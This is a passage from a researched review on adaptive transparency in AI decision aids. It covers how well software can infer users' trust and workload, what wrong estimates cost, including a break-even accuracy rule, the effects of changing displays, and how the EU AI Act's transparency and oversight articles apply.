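Most of this work adapts an assistant's text to the model or lets the user choose how much to read. The simulated rule for wording uncertainty responds to the model's confidence, so users would see the same words regardless of their workload or trust. That is probably the right design for uncertainty, because a system that sounded more confident to reassure a distrustful user would give them worse information.

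Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with a small language model did adapt to users' reported trust, but did not infer their workload or adjust how sure the model sounded.

Meske and colleagues also propose explanations that would adapt to users' knowledge and situation, but they illustrate the idea with five interface mock-ups rather than a tested system.

Results from Palod and colleagues hint that it could be worth adapting explanations to what users already know. People who said they knew the answer judged the model correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and 62% of the time with arguments on both sides. People who said they couldn't solve the problem did so 47% of the time with no explanation and 57% with two-sided arguments. Such arguments might therefore help people who can't solve a problem but distract those who already know the answer. However, few participants said they knew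 an answer, and the researchers did not design an assistant around this difference.

Controls such as the button that opened He and Liu's hidden list let users choose whether to see more. They keep the text on screen short, but they help only people who use them, and most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source. A short statement of the model's confidence could stay visible, like the red message in the apartment experiments, while the longer reasoning remains behind a button.

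## What goes wrong when the estimate is wrong?

When an adaptive system misjudges its user, the user may not be able to tell. For example, if the software wrongly classifies a careful user as overloaded and removes an explanation, the user sees only a shorter display. How often this happens depends on how accurately the software can estimate trust and workload from the signals available to it.

### Guessing trust from the record of an interaction

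Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether software could estimate users' trust without asking them to rate it. They used 45 sessions (1,350 problems) to tune five methods and another 30 sessions (900 problems) to test them:

- **Recent accuracy:** how many of the AI's last five answers were right.
- **Difference in ability:** how much more accurate the AI had been than the user's unaided answers.
- **Running score:** a score that rises after each right answer from the AI and falls after each wrong one, with recent answers counting most.
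- **Weighted running score:** the same, except that answers count for more when the AI is more confident.
- **Regression:** a linear model that predicts how much trust will change after each problem.

| Method | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent accuracy | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Difference in ability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running score | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
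| Weighted running score | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

F1 combines the share of flagged moments that were real with the share of real moments that the method flagged. A perfect method scores 1. If a method scores 0.5, half of its flags might be false alarms, and it might also miss half of the real moments. If a third of all moments were low-trust ones, a method that flagged every moment would also score 0.5.

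Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that such surface features do not reliably identify moments of low or high trust. The regression followed trust best overall but was worse than both running scores at finding high trust. A method can therefore track the general rise and fall of trust and still miss the extremes that should trigger a change.

However, the four simple methods ignore whether the user accepted the advice and how long the user took. Three of them use only the AI's record, so two people who saw the same answers would get the same trust estimate even if only one of them was impressed. The test is therefore stronger evidence against inferring trust from the AI's record than against inferring it from the user's behaviour.

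People's behaviour does give some information about their trust. In the researchers' first experiment, how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it correlated strongly with their reported trust (0.80 to 0.95). But these correlations use averages for each trust rating, pooled over many decisions and people, whereas a controller has to estimate one person's trust from a few decisions.

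When a task has natural breaks, asking people how much they trust the AI may be better than guessing. Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether reporting trust changed how people relied on the AI and found no effect.

Sensors could add information, but they are not yet a solution. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) used light sensors in a cap to measure blood oxygen in the brains of 38 students. The students worked in pairs with a simulated agent, placing crime-prevention resources as pins on a map of Denver. Part of the prefrontal cortex was more active in the 15 seconds before a student moved one of the agent's pins than when the student left it alone. The difference was significant when the agent explained its choices (p = .01) and when it was reliable (p < .01).

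Eloy and colleagues compared group averages and left training a predictive model for later work, though they say prediction from such data is feasible. The signal may also depend on the display, so a controller that learned to recognise distrust while explanations were on might lose the signal after turning them off.

### Caught mistakes and careful checking

A user who rejects advice may distrust the system or may have spotted an error. The hypothetical armour participant who used the thermal images well accepted 90% of correct "light" recommendations and 20% of wrong ones. About 77% of this person's rejections were of wrong advice, yet the armour model would treat almost any rejection as strong evidence of low trust.

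Two of the armour policies show the images only when trust appears very high, so using the images to catch a mistake could cause this participant to lose them at the next building.

A system can partly distinguish distrust from good judgement if it gets quick feedback on whether its advice was right. In the armour task, searching the building provides that feedback. The system could then leave its trust estimate unchanged when the user rejects wrong advice, and lower it when the user rejects good advice several times in a row. This is harder outside the laboratory, where, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge, people and systems often get no immediate feedback. For example, a driver who brakes may never learn whether the car would have stopped on its own.

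Slow responses are just as ambiguous. In the map task, students took about 14 seconds longer to move the agent's pins when the agent was unreliable (p = .02). Eloy and colleagues interpret this as higher mental demand, although the increase in students' own ratings of mental demand was only marginally significant (p = .06). The students may also have been taking more time to check the agent's work. If so, a controller that shortened explanations whenever people slowed down would give them less information just as the agent became less reliable.

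The mistake could also look like a success. A participant answers slowly while studying seven thermal images, so the controller removes the images to reduce workload. With less to look at, the participant answers faster, and the estimated workload falls even if the participant now accepts more bad advice.

To distinguish care from overload, a system needs data on how the user spent the time before deciding. Someone who looks at each image and then decides correctly is probably checking, while someone who keeps switching between unrelated tasks and makes more mistakes may be overloaded. Detecting these signs requires eye tracking or quick feedback on the decision, and a careful person can be overloaded too.

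### How often the estimate has to be right

Whether a fallible estimate is good enough depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose that a correct adaptation gains *b* points compared with the best fixed display, and a mistaken one loses *h*. If the estimate is right with probability *p*, the average result of adapting is:

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

Changing the system's transparency helps on average only when *p*, the probability that the estimate is right, is greater than *h*/(*b* + *h*), where *b* is the benefit of a correct change and *h* is the harm of a mistaken one. If the harm equals the benefit, the estimate has to be right more than half the time. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the estimate has to be right more than 90% of the time.

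Here *p* is the accuracy of the estimate when the controller acts on it, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose the user is overloaded in 20 of 100 moments, and a detector flags 16 of those 20 but also 16 of the other 80. It classifies 80 of the 100 moments correctly, but half of its flags are wrong.

Suppose the controller hides an explanation after each alarm, which gains 3 points if the user is overloaded and loses 5 if not. The break-even accuracy is 5/8, or 62.5%, so this detector does more harm than good. A stricter detector flags only ten of the overloaded moments but raises just four false alarms. Another option is to fold the explanation behind a button instead of removing it, which gains only 2 points when correct but loses only 1 when mistaken. With these invented numbers, the results are:

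| Detector | Change to the display | Correct changes | Mistaken changes | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Hide the explanation | 16 | 16 | −32 |
| Strict | Hide the explanation | 10 | 4 | +10 |
| Loose | Fold it behind a button | 16 | 16 | +16 |
| Strict | Fold it behind a button | 10 | 4 | +16 |

When the explanation disappears completely, the strict detector does better than a more sensitive one, even though it misses half of the overloaded moments. Where mistakes do little harm, the designer can use a detector that acts more often.

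Srinivasan and Thomason observe that a company making an aid for clinicians may worry more about over-reliance than under-reliance, because the company could be liable for the results. They suggest a function that weighs the two concerns against each other and could also help decide when to intervene.

### When the display keeps changing

Changing the display may itself have drawbacks, even when the estimate is right. The armour model doesn't account for them because it was fitted to data from fixed displays. Akash and colleagues suggest retraining it on data that include display changes.

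Research on switching automation gives some idea of how a wrong estimate could affect users. For a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan (2023) had 40 people do several cockpit-style tasks for 20 minutes. One task, keeping a circle on a target, alternated between manual and automatic control. Participants' pupils were wider in the 5, 15 and 30 seconds after a switch than in the same length of time before it, but the difference was not significant over 60 seconds. Performance did not change significantly in the 30 seconds around a switch.

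Rowan concludes that switching temporarily increases workload. The increase may not last 30 seconds, though, because a brief jump in the first five seconds could account for the higher 30-second average. These switches also gave people a task or took one away. Changing the display doesn't change the task, so it may increase workload less.

Even a little effort per change matters if changes are frequent. If each change in the example above also took one point of effort, the strict detector's gain of 10 from hiding explanations would become a loss of 4. Only the strict detector with the button would still have a net gain, of 2 points.

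Users may also struggle to understand a system that treats them differently from one moment to the next. In *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent*, Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues (2018) raise this problem for an artificial co-pilot in military helicopters that gives more or less help depending on the crew's workload. These changes could make it hard for the crew to form a stable mental model of its behavior. The researchers therefore had the agent communicate more about its interventions, in a more human-like way. In an experiment, this improved situation awareness and made the agent seem more intelligent.

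*Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020), a later paper with overlapping authors, reports better performance as well as better situation awareness. It may describe the same experiment, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. The results suggest that an adaptive agent should explain its interventions. But the experiment tested the added explanations, so it doesn't show how much confusion the adaptation caused. The agent also changed its assistance rather than its transparency level, and a display that explained every change in its own transparency would give a busy user more to read.

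A controller can also react to the effects of its own changes. An unfamiliar display slows the user down, the slower response raises the estimated workload, and the controller changes the display again. One remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the controller might hide details when the estimated chance of high workload passes 80% and restore them only when it falls below 40%. An estimate moving between 55% and 65% would repeatedly cross a single threshold of 60% but would cross neither of these. The controller could also ignore the first few responses after each change. Both remedies make the display steadier but slower to react when the user's state really changes.

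### One model for everyone

A model can be accurate on average but consistently wrong about one person. Because the armour model uses the same response-time curves for everybody, it would classify someone who always takes two seconds to respond as overloaded, even when they are relaxed.

Eloy and colleagues identify individual differences as a source of ambiguity and favour POMDPs because they represent uncertainty. But a POMDP's belief represents uncertainty only about the user's state, not about whether the model fits the user. The armour model can therefore assign a very high probability of overload to someone who simply reads slowly.

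Fitting a separate model for each person would take far more data. Each participant in the armour experiment made 45 decisions across 12 combinations of recommendation, previous accuracy and transparency level, an average of fewer than four per combination.

A more practical approach would keep most of the shared model and personalise a few parts, such as how quickly someone usually responds to each display and how often they agree. This would require:

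- easy and hard tasks at every transparency level, to learn how the person responds when relaxed and when busy;
- occasional ratings of trust and workload, to check what the behaviour means for that person;
- repeated calibration, because people get faster with practice and their opinion of the system changes.

Vogl and colleagues considered physiological signals too noisy and too specific to each person for real-time use. In their Army experiment, they instead calculated workload from the tasks in progress, having modelled all 192 combinations of subtasks in advance. The resulting estimate is steady and easy to inspect, but it doesn't account for the person's capacity, so a tired novice and a rested expert doing the same tasks would get the same estimate.

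A shared model may also be repeatedly wrong about the same people. Someone who reads slowly, works in a second language or has a disability that delays their responses could always look overloaded and so always get less information. Srinivasan and Thomason recruited only fluent English speakers in the UK and the US, and caution that people from other countries and cultures may behave differently.

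### Deciding what someone does not see

There is a good case for simplifying a busy user's display. Every display leaves something out, and a warning buried among details may be as useless as one never shown. Dorneich (2012) describes a system that decided whether to interrupt users based on the message's priority, the users' workload and the state of the system. This improved overloaded users' performance on their main task.

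The same study also found that users' overall situation awareness on secondary tasks got worse. When holding messages back helps users concentrate, they also know less about what those messages contain.

The objection to adaptive transparency is that what users learn depends on a hidden guess about them. A fixed display also reflects its designer's guesses, but users can train with it, inspectors can examine it, and everyone knows what it leaves out. Users of an adaptive display may be unable to correct the estimate, or even know that it exists, yet they remain responsible for the decision. Two operators working with the same data could also make different choices because the software showed one of them less of it.

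A minimum display would limit the damage. It could always show what the system is doing, any faults or warnings, unusually high uncertainty, and how to take control. The break-even rule helps decide what to include. If missing a warning does 99 times as much harm as hiding it does good, hiding it is worthwhile only when the estimate is right more than 99% of the time. No method that Srinivasan and Thomason tested comes close to that accuracy, so the warning should stay on screen whatever the estimate. Users could add to this minimum by setting their own limits in advance.

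When the system shortens the display, it could show a small notice that details are hidden and let the user open them with one press. The system should also record what it showed, so that investigators can find out what the user could have known. The minimum display and the notice both take some attention, so they limit how much a controller can simplify.

Srinivasan and Thomason recommend disclosing that an assistant is modelling its users' trust, and warn against using such models to manipulate people. They also say that selective transparency may not suit every context. Disclosure could affect the estimate, since a user who knows that slow answers lead to a simpler display might start to hurry. Testing the notice with users could show whether this happens, but the possibility is a poor reason to keep the modelling secret.

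### What the EU AI Act requires

For systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires providers to make the system's operation transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that include information on the system's accuracy and limitations.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

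According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes and leaves cars to separate vehicle rules, so these articles would not directly bind the armour robot or the Level 2 car.

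Neither article specifies how much a screen must show at each moment, so neither rules out adaptive transparency. But a controller that hid signs of a malfunction from a user it estimated to be busy would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that overseers be able to notice anomalies. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe the technical measures that help people interpret the output, which would probably include an adaptive display. The instructions go to the organisation using the system, so the person at the screen may still need the notice.
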